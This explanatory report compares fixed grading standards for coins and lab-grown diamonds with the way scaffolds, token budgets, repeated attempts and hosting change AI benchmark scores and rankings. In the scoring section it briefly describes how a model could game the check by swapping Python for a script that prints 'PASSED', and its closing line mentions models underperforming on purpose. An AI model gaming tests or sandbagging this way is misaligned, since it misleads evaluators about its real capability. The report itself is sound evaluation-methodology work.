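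PCGS and NGC originally returned many damaged or altered coins without grades, in plastic sleeves that collectors called "body bags". They later introduced "details" grades, which separate altered coins from ordinary ones and give the owner more information than a refusal. These grades do little to rank altered coins against each other, because "AU Details, Cleaned" may describe a coin with a few faint hairlines or one scrubbed with a wire brush. Early American Coppers' net grades allow such a ranking, but they require graders to judge how much the damage matters.

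### When nearly every stone gets a high grade

GIA has changed how it grades laboratory-grown diamonds more than once. It began accepting them in 2006, initially with only four clarity grades (VVS, VS, SI and I), according to National Jeweler's *GIA Reverting to More General Terminology for Lab-Grown Diamonds* (2025). In 2020 it adopted the same specific colour and clarity grades it used for natural stones. GIA cautioned at the time that the shared terms did not reflect "nature's continuum of rarity", as Graff reported in *GIA’s New Reports for Lab-Grown Diamonds Are Out*.

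Manufacturers then became so good at growing diamonds that the grades separated few of them. Of the manufactured diamonds GIA had received since 2022, 95% were in the three colourless grades (D, E and F) and 98% had VS1 clarity or higher. In GIA's *Change reflects narrow color and clarity range of the manufactured product* (2025), Moses said that terms made for the wide range of natural diamonds were "no longer relevant" to manufactured ones. That October, GIA replaced those terms with the categories Premium and Standard for manufactured diamonds.

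These figures don't fully explain the change. VS1 or higher still includes five clarity grades, and some buyers may care which one a stone has. Moses had defended broad categories in 2016 because laboratory-grown stones would not have the same range as mined ones, yet GIA adopted the detailed scale four years later. Another reason given in the 2025 announcement was to help consumers understand that the two products have different origins. GIA could have separated the best stones more finely by examining them at a higher magnification, but their grades would no longer have been comparable with those of natural diamonds.

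The new categories also combine very different stones. Under GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025), a Premium diamond needs VVS clarity, D colour, and excellent polish and symmetry, and a round one also needs an excellent cut. A stone that meets the minimum requirements but misses any Premium requirement is Standard, according to GIA's *Laboratory-Grown Diamond Assessment Criteria* (2025). A Flawless stone of E colour is therefore in the same category as a VS2 stone of J colour, five colour grades lower. A stone that fails any minimum requirement gets no assessment.

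GIA's older reports remain valid, and readers can convert their grades to the new categories, but they can't recover the detailed grades from a new assessment. If a 2022 report gives a round diamond D colour, VVS2 clarity and excellent cut, polish and symmetry, the stone would meet today's requirements for Premium. But a stone assessed as Premium in 2026 could have any clarity from VVS2 to Flawless.

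## How much does an AI model's score depend on the conditions of the test?

Changing the test conditions can move an AI model's score by less than one percentage point or by more than twenty. Testers choose the prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scorer. They also set the *reasoning effort*, which controls how long a model works through a problem before answering, and decide what *feedback* it gets after each attempt. The remaining condition is the *hosting*, the computers that run the model and its tools. Many of these choices make little difference on a simple quiz, but they matter more when a model has to spend hours writing and running programs.

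### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, is one of the simpler benchmarks to run, since a tester only has to send the model each question with four possible answers and an instruction. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found that four popular software packages all worded the instruction differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This is weak evidence that the settings mattered, because scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings, and the differences between settings were not statistically significant on so few questions.

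The choice of scaffold can matter much more. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a product of the model's developer, Anthropic. The paper also notes that researchers often report gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in models.

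Some models are much more sensitive to the scaffold than others. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks involving several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.3% of tasks with Claude Code but 69.8% with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across scaffolds. Switching from Claude Code to Codex would therefore change the gap between the two models by more than 20 points.

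Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some of that spread may come from the models rather than the scaffolds, because the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and at least one of the others to the newer Opus 4.5.

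Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, also found mostly small effects when they ran three recent models on a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. The table shows the percentage of the 642 tasks that each model solved.

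| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task with all three scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold could barely change their scores. It had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with Pi. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found an even larger contrast. Changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by up to eight points, but its tokens per solved task by up to 40-fold. An inefficient scaffold might therefore lower a model's score much more when the test sets a low token limit than when it sets a high one.

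Small tests can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 simulated customer-service tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%, a difference of four tasks. This was the largest apparent scaffold effect. But when the researchers repeated a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks, half as many as in the GPT-4o comparison. Coin World's test of grading services did not include such a repeat.

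*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds much as one might compare graders, by testing whether they rank the same models in the same order across nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. It measures reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked, so 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models alone. A leaderboard could therefore help a buyer choose a combination and still be a poor guide to which model is more capable.

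Adding tasks does not solve this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise no higher than

V_m / (V_m + V_ms / n),

where V_m is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V_ms is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. In Hardy and colleagues' data, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the others three, however, so the estimates are rough. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.15, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

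Access to a single tool can change what a test measures. Before Dan and colleagues closed off the internet, one leading model copied published solutions word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark had partly measured whether a model could find the answer, but with the site blocked, the model had to write it or remember it from training.

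Reasoning effort can affect scores enough that Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as two different models. More reasoning does not always help, though. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. The setting also has to reach the model. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels when it ran on Amazon's service through an intermediary, because the service did not receive the correct setting.

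### Hosting and scoring

When a model writes and runs programs, the memory and processors available to it are part of the test conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a program the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same, but the score was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

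Raising resources to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. Scores hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With even more resources, scores rose by almost four percentage points, while crashes fell by only another 1.6. The model could then install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests, so it solved tasks that it previously could not. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 percentage points.

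Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless both testers document and match their settings. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits on time, memory and processing power for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with much more of each than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores.

The company that hosts the model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies and found differences for every model. Some companies cut answers short, and others returned errors when they received too many requests. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published results, so a more careful tester would see smaller differences. Epoch AI also reports a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points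 higher on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, through MiniMax's own connection than through the standard one that many testers use. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy services respond more slowly, but it has not measured the effect.

Faults in scoring can affect a score more than any of these conditions. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of them. The most common fault in the tasks was a hidden test that required something the instructions did not mention. In one task, the program had to report an application's name as "Sample", but models that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app" and failed. The scoring program also wrongly failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because it could not install its tests over a file that the model had correctly edited.

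Other faults raised scores. The original program scored each model's work on the same virtual computer the model had just used, so a model could replace the Python program there with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without attempting the task. Dan and colleagues now copy the model's changes to a fresh computer before scoring them. Their best system solves 99.4% of the corrected tasks, so most of the remaining failures on the old version were probably due to the benchmark rather than the models. Terminal-Bench (2026) found a similar effect after 28 tasks were corrected for version 2.1. Models solved several of these that none had solved before, and no task remained unsolved.

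### Larger token budgets on five benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues varied the token budget, the feedback and the number of attempts while keeping the scaffold fixed. The FrontierMath runs described earlier were part of this experiment, which used five benchmarks. The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

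The researchers also used two sets of cybersecurity results that AISI had collected earlier under similar conditions, always with feedback. In one, ten models with budgets of up to 50 million tokens attempted 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. In the other, five models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

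To show how scores change with the budget, the paper plots what this report calls a *capability curve*, a model's score against the computing effort it may spend. For a budget of t tokens and N runs, the height of the curve is

C(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · [kᵢ ≤ t].

Here sᵢ is the best score that run i reaches, and kᵢ is the number of tokens the model has used when it first reaches that score. The bracket equals 1 if kᵢ is within the budget and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model solves a problem in four of five runs, after 0.4, 2, 6 and 9 million tokens. Its score is 20% at one million tokens, 40% at three million and 80% at ten million. Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs, but they have to assume that a model with a smaller budget would have worked in the same way until it stopped.

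The paper compares its large budgets with those other testers typically use. To find the typical budgets, the researchers checked 61 published sources, but 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not report how many answers a model could submit. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers used their own runs to convert published limits on time or turns into tokens. The table shows the average gain from the top of the typical range to the full budget.

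| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

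The two large gains are also the least certain. One FrontierMath problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain there is about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have been trained on some of the public problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit of 64,000 tokens applies only to what the model writes, while McFadyen and colleagues also count what it reads. Their models would therefore reach 64,000 tokens sooner than models in other tests, which may account for part of the 12-point gain.

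Raising the token budget to more than 600 times the usual one hardly changed scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against doctors' criteria. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can use them to check its work, for example by running a program, and a medical conversation offers no such check. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the scoring could also have caused the plateau.

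It is hard to tell whether a curve has levelled off. The paper counts a curve as still rising if its slope at the full budget is at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. On FrontierMath, each curve with or without feedback is based on 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points, enough to make a flat curve count as rising. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving by this standard, even though the average gain beyond 7.3 million tokens was only 1.3 points.

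Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks more consistently, though not always with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving. A budget that was ample for a model in mid-2025 could therefore have been too small for its successor. This makes it harder to decide whether every model should get the same budget.

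### Two different gains on software tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post from July 2026, appears to contradict the table. It reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% as the budget grew from one million to ten million tokens. The paper finds gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

The figures differ because they start from different budgets. AISI starts at one million tokens, near the bottom of the typical range for both benchmarks. The paper starts at the top, at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two comparisons don't even overlap, since AISI stops at ten million tokens. Both results can be true if models improve a great deal over the first several million tokens and very little afterwards. (AISI also doesn't specify whether its 25% is a relative increase or a difference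 in percentage points, so the gap between the two figures may be smaller than it looks.)

The fairer starting point depends on how many tokens testers usually allow. TerminalBench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. The paper's figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, which few tasks can have. For most tasks, a typical test probably stops much closer to one million tokens, and its score may fall well short of what the same model could reach with ten million. The paper's small gain on TerminalBench is therefore reassuring only about tests with the longest time limits.

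### Repeated attempts and feedback

Many published tests accept only one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed many more, and scores rose on all five benchmarks between a model's first answer and its best. The table gives the average increase in points across both feedback conditions, then the increase under each.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
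| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, further attempts added about 14 points, while raising the token limit above its usual level added almost nothing. Models got most of the benefit from their first three or four answers, well before they ran out of tokens. Runs usually ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, models kept improving for about a dozen answers.

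Feedback made a clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Telling a model that its answer is wrong signals that it should keep looking, but also lets it keep guessing, so the researchers left out the exam's multiple-choice questions. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but less so for expert questions that nobody has answered yet.

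The scoring rule also favours repeated attempts, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. In those cases, a user who sees only the final answer would miss the good one.

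Testers can also divide a fixed budget among several independent runs and count the task as solved if any run succeeds. Replacing one long run with ten short ones raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant a score above the median. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did slightly worse, presumably because a tenth of the budget was too little for the hardest problems.

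A correct answer on a model's fifth try is a real success, provided the scorer is right, whereas a coin that reaches MS-65 on its fifth submission is no better than it was on the first. But the model's success is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is correct.

### Time horizons in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, larger budgets kept raising scores for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so a similar gain beyond that would take about 800 million tokens if the pattern held. A run at the 50-million limit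 cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the total cost depended mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

AISI often summarises its cyber results as a *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. To find it, AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

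For these horizons, AISI deliberately limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the limit makes results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit works much like the 10x loupe, which fixes the magnification at which diamonds are graded.

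By July, AISI had also estimated time horizons at larger token budgets. For the best models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve a task, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit organisation that also measures time horizons. The relationship was roughly

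tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person 60 times as long would therefore need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. Suppose a one-hour task needs 1.5 million tokens, and the number needed grows in proportion to the time a person takes. A budget of 2.5 million is enough for the one-hour task, but a ten-hour task would need 15 million. A model that could do both with enough tokens would pass the first and fail the second, and the tester would conclude that it could not handle long tasks. The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, is a real example. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

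Individual tasks can differ greatly from this pattern. In May, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, although each would take an expert at least eight hours. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work, and the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model.

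The token limit can also make progress look slower. Stopping at 2.5 million tokens has little effect on an older model that can do only short tasks, but it prevents a newer one from finishing the long tasks that distinguish it from its predecessors. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covered a longer period, beginning in late 2024, and left out some of the strongest recent models.

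These figures are much less certain than the direction of the effect. AISI's capture-the-flag suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, few of which had human timings, and in May the longest was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The trend is also based on only a few models. Like McFadyen and colleagues, AISI used one family of simple scaffolds, so a model with a better scaffold might reach the same horizon with fewer tokens, or a longer horizon with the same number of tokens.

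The horizons are also for the best models of mid-2026, which others have since overtaken. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

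## Should every AI model be tested under the same conditions or under those that suit it best?

If two models get different scores under different conditions, a reader can't tell whether the models or the conditions made the difference. Giving both the same prompt, scaffold and token budget removes that doubt. But a prompt or token budget that suits one model may hold another back, so identical conditions can make a model look less able than it is. Fitting the conditions to each model guards against this, but then the conditions may explain part of the difference in scores.

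*InferenceBench* (2026), which asks models to make AI software run faster, uses different scaffolds for different models. It runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 in OpenCode. Many customers use the models this way, but a gap in scores between Claude and GLM-5 could come from the model or the scaffold. The results also apply only to particular scaffold versions, such as Claude Code 2.1.114, because companies may change their scaffolds and don't document all of their internal workings.

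*ISO-Bench* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then tests both in a shared scaffold, a modified version of ByteDance's open-source TRAE-Agent. Each combination gets 120 minutes. Because both models use the same scaffold in TRAE-Agent, it can't explain differences between their results there. Comparing Claude's results in Claude Code and TRAE-Agent shows how much the scaffold affects its performance.

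Testing each model under the conditions that suit it best is fair only if evaluators put equal effort into finding those conditions for every model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. Those two may look stronger, relative to the others, than they would have with equal tuning. The same paper cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, so unequal effort could easily outweigh a real difference between models.

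Developers also have an interest in the result. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. Contributors may choose their own prompts. When the researchers gave one model its best prompt and left the others with the default, the rankings changed, so a contributor could distort the leaderboard by tuning the prompt for its own model.

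### How much do tuned prompts change a ranking?

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that testers should tune the prompt for each model before choosing one for a particular job. They had GPT-4o repeatedly suggest better instructions for each of five models on eight sets of tasks. They then compared the rankings before and after tuning with *Kendall's tau*, which, when there are no ties, is

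τ = (C − D) / P,

where C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order, D is the number that swap, and P is the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs. If six pairs keep their order and four swap, tau is 0.2. The average in the study was 0.23, so tuning rearranged much of the ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small open model moved into first place.

Some of this reshuffling was probably chance. Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal models as much as one between models far apart. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the models already did well before tuning and gained little from it, yet tau was slightly below zero. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the tuning to see how much the results varied. Their models all date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before answering.

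*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks. When each model had its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning, o3 Mini had led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3%, but with the best prompts it trailed by 78.4% to 80.6%. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is about three points. The change on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, is more convincing because o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappeared.

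But most of the improvement came from a prompt that every model could share. Asking every model to reason step by step raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the more elaborate tuning methods raised it only to 66.3%. With the shared step-by-step prompt, Claude matched o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench. The original prompt had probably favoured o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, because it didn't need to be asked to reason step by step. A tester who suspects a shared prompt is unfair could therefore look for a better shared prompt before tuning one for each model.

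Other evidence suggests that rankings are fairly robust. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the rank order stayed stable. Hardy and colleagues, however, found that rankings of models alone could be quite unreliable. Both findings can be right if weak models stay below strong ones while models with similar scores swap places. In that case, a stable overall ranking would be little help to a buyer choosing among the top three models.

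### The Network's rule for answers and scores

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and graders, but says that how far testers standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. Testers should hold a prompt constant if they want to know how models respond to it. Measuring what a model is capable of requires conditions that bring out its best performance, since a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what it could achieve with a better one.

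AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the Network had already agreed that an evaluation's purpose should determine its conditions. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes should test it with the software and spending limits the hospital will use. A government that wants to know whether criminals could use the same model to attack the hospital should try much harder to bring out its abilities.

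In the Network's terms, the 10x loupe is part of scoring, which the Network recommends keeping uniform. Diamond graders' success with a fixed lens is therefore a good argument for using the same scorer on every model, but a weak one for giving every model the same prompt.

Even with AI, the line between how a model works and how it is scored is not always clear. If a model is allowed five answers and only the best one counts, the five attempts are part of how it works, and counting the best is a scoring rule. Testers who let each model make as many attempts as suits it would also need to decide how to score those attempts consistently across models.

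For testers who do adjust the conditions, the Network recommends three separate sets of test items:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% of items | Adjusting prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% of items | The final reported score only |

Testers should also record each change, the reason for it, its effect, and any settings they discarded. An outsider could then see whether one model got fifty rounds of tuning and another got two, though the Network does not require equal effort.

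Setting aside questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, of which a tester might keep about 50 for the final score. For a model that answers 70% correctly, the usual 95% margin of error would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 13. Tuning may remove an unfair disadvantage, but the smaller test may be too imprecise to show the effect. The Network treats its percentages as a starting point, and a tester with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share.

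Testers also have to decide which failures to repair. In March 2024, METR proposed sorting failures by how easily testers could fix them. If a fault in the scaffold cuts off the instructions, testers should correct it and run the task again, even during the final test. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, they may try to improve its performance on practice tasks but must let a failure in the final test stand. Some cases fall in between, such as when a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. METR allows testers to treat these cases either way.

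METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. They resemble the exemptions in NGC's definition of a 70, which cover faults from the mint but not later damage. Two testers could follow the same procedure and still disagree about which failures to excuse, so METR suggests that an outsider review the records of failed runs.

The Network's guidance does not fully cover agents (systems in which a model uses tools over many steps), although many of its practices apply to them. Members planned to give agents particular attention next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

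### When a larger budget reverses the ranking

Suppose that two invented models, A and B, take the same test with the same scaffold, prompt and scorer:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 35% |
| 10 million | 45% | 60% |

A tester who allows one million tokens reports that A is better by five points. Another, who allows ten million, reports that B is better by fifteen. Both gave the models identical conditions, and neither made a mistake. If each model gains steadily with every multiplication of the budget, then at a budget of t million tokens their scores in per cent are

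A(t) = 40 + 5 log₁₀ t and B(t) = 35 + 25 log₁₀ t.

The curves cross where 5 = 20 log₁₀ t, at about 1.8 million tokens. A leads below that budget and B leads above it. Matching the budgets makes the comparison fair at the chosen budget, but the result may not be representative of other budgets.

A widening gap between models is probably more common than a complete reversal of their ranking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that models trained with more computing power scored higher at any test-time budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training computing power took about 25 times as much computing power at test time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually began to succeed at smaller budgets and then improved faster than older ones, so the gap tended to widen as budgets grew.

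Reversals seem more likely between models of similar strength, or on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### What should testers measure?

In a July 2026 note, METR describes ways to summarise curves like those of A and B. *Expenditure* in the note can mean tokens, money or time. For a human comparison, suppose an expert scores 45% on the same test after two hours and 60% after five.

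| Measure | Result for A and B | When it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | A leads at 1 million tokens, B at 10 million | Curves flatten early, or the budget matches the intended use |
| Score at the plateau | None yet, since both are still rising | Curves flatten at a budget the tester can afford |
| Expenditure at a fixed score | For 40%, A needs 1 million tokens and B 1.6 million; for 45%, A needs 10 million and B 2.5 million | Buyers want the cheapest model for a known standard of work |
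| Returns to expenditure | A gains 5 points per tenfold increase, B gains 25 | Curves keep rising at large budgets |
| Human time for the same score | At 10 million tokens, A matches two hours of work and B five | Readers want to relate a score to human work |

Even a fixed target score does not settle which model is better, because A needs fewer tokens to reach 40% and B needs fewer to reach 45%. At a target of 60%, the formula above gives ten billion tokens for A, but this extrapolates too far to mean much. METR points out that if a model cannot reach the target score at all, no finite budget is enough.

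A score at a fixed token budget can still be useful when scores are still rising with the budget, because a small budget, such as AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, may show differences between models that would all get nearly full marks with a larger one.

Expressing a score as an amount of human work makes it easier to interpret, but the tester still has to choose a budget. Model A matches two hours of expert work only because the tester stopped it at ten million tokens. METR's usual time horizon, which is like AISI's but uses a success rate of 50%, also depends on the budget.

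METR's *expenditure horizon* instead uses the whole curve. It is the largest sum at which an AI system does at least as well as a person with the same sum to spend. An AI system might do better than a person when each has $100, but worse when each has $5,000. The measure suits tasks on which both keep improving with more money. Small errors can change it greatly if the two curves run nearly parallel, and it has no finite value if the AI system is better at every sum. In that case, testers can still divide what a person costs by what a model costs to reach the same score. If the person costs $500 and the model $5, the ratio is 100.

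Comparisons between people and AI systems often give the two unequal resources. According to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by researchers at METR, people scored about twice as high as the best AI system on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, but had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a task might take hundreds of dollars of human labour, while the AI runs cost at most a few dollars. The post recommends letting an AI system continue until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would, and many published tests stop sooner than that.

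### The margin between the test and its users

The 10x rule works partly because buyers usually look less closely than graders do. Most people see a diamond in a ring without a lens, and they would notice an inclusion just too small to see at 10x only if it were about ten times as wide. Graders can therefore ignore what appears only at 40x without misleading many buyers about how clean a stone looks. This margin doesn't protect buyers from everything, as fracture filling shows. The magnification dates from the 1930s and remains useful partly because human eyesight changes little.

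An AI test has a similar margin only if its token budget exceeds what real users or attackers will spend. One way to express the margin is

m = T × p / S,

where T is the test budget in tokens, p is the price of a token and S is the amount of money someone will spend on the task. A value above 1 means the test allows more than that person will use. Suppose that a test allows 50 million tokens, a million tokens cost $1, and a user will spend $10. The user can buy 10 million tokens, so m is 5. If the price falls to 10 cents per million, the same $10 buys 100 million tokens and m falls to 0.5. The user now gives the model twice as many tokens as the tester did, although neither the model nor the user's spending has changed.

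This is already a practical problem in testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than tests typically allow. Its own runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so an attacker with $1,000 could pay for roughly a hundred. The attacker might instead spend the money on one much longer run, and the original test provides no direct evidence of what a model could do in that run.

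A margin in the token budget matters only while more tokens improve results. On HealthBench, scores levelled off early, so a user with a much larger budget would probably gain little. AISI is therefore trying to define *minimum informative budgets* by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. This is better than choosing a large round number, but a new scaffold could make scores rise again. A plateau also doesn't rule out that the model is underperforming on purpose.

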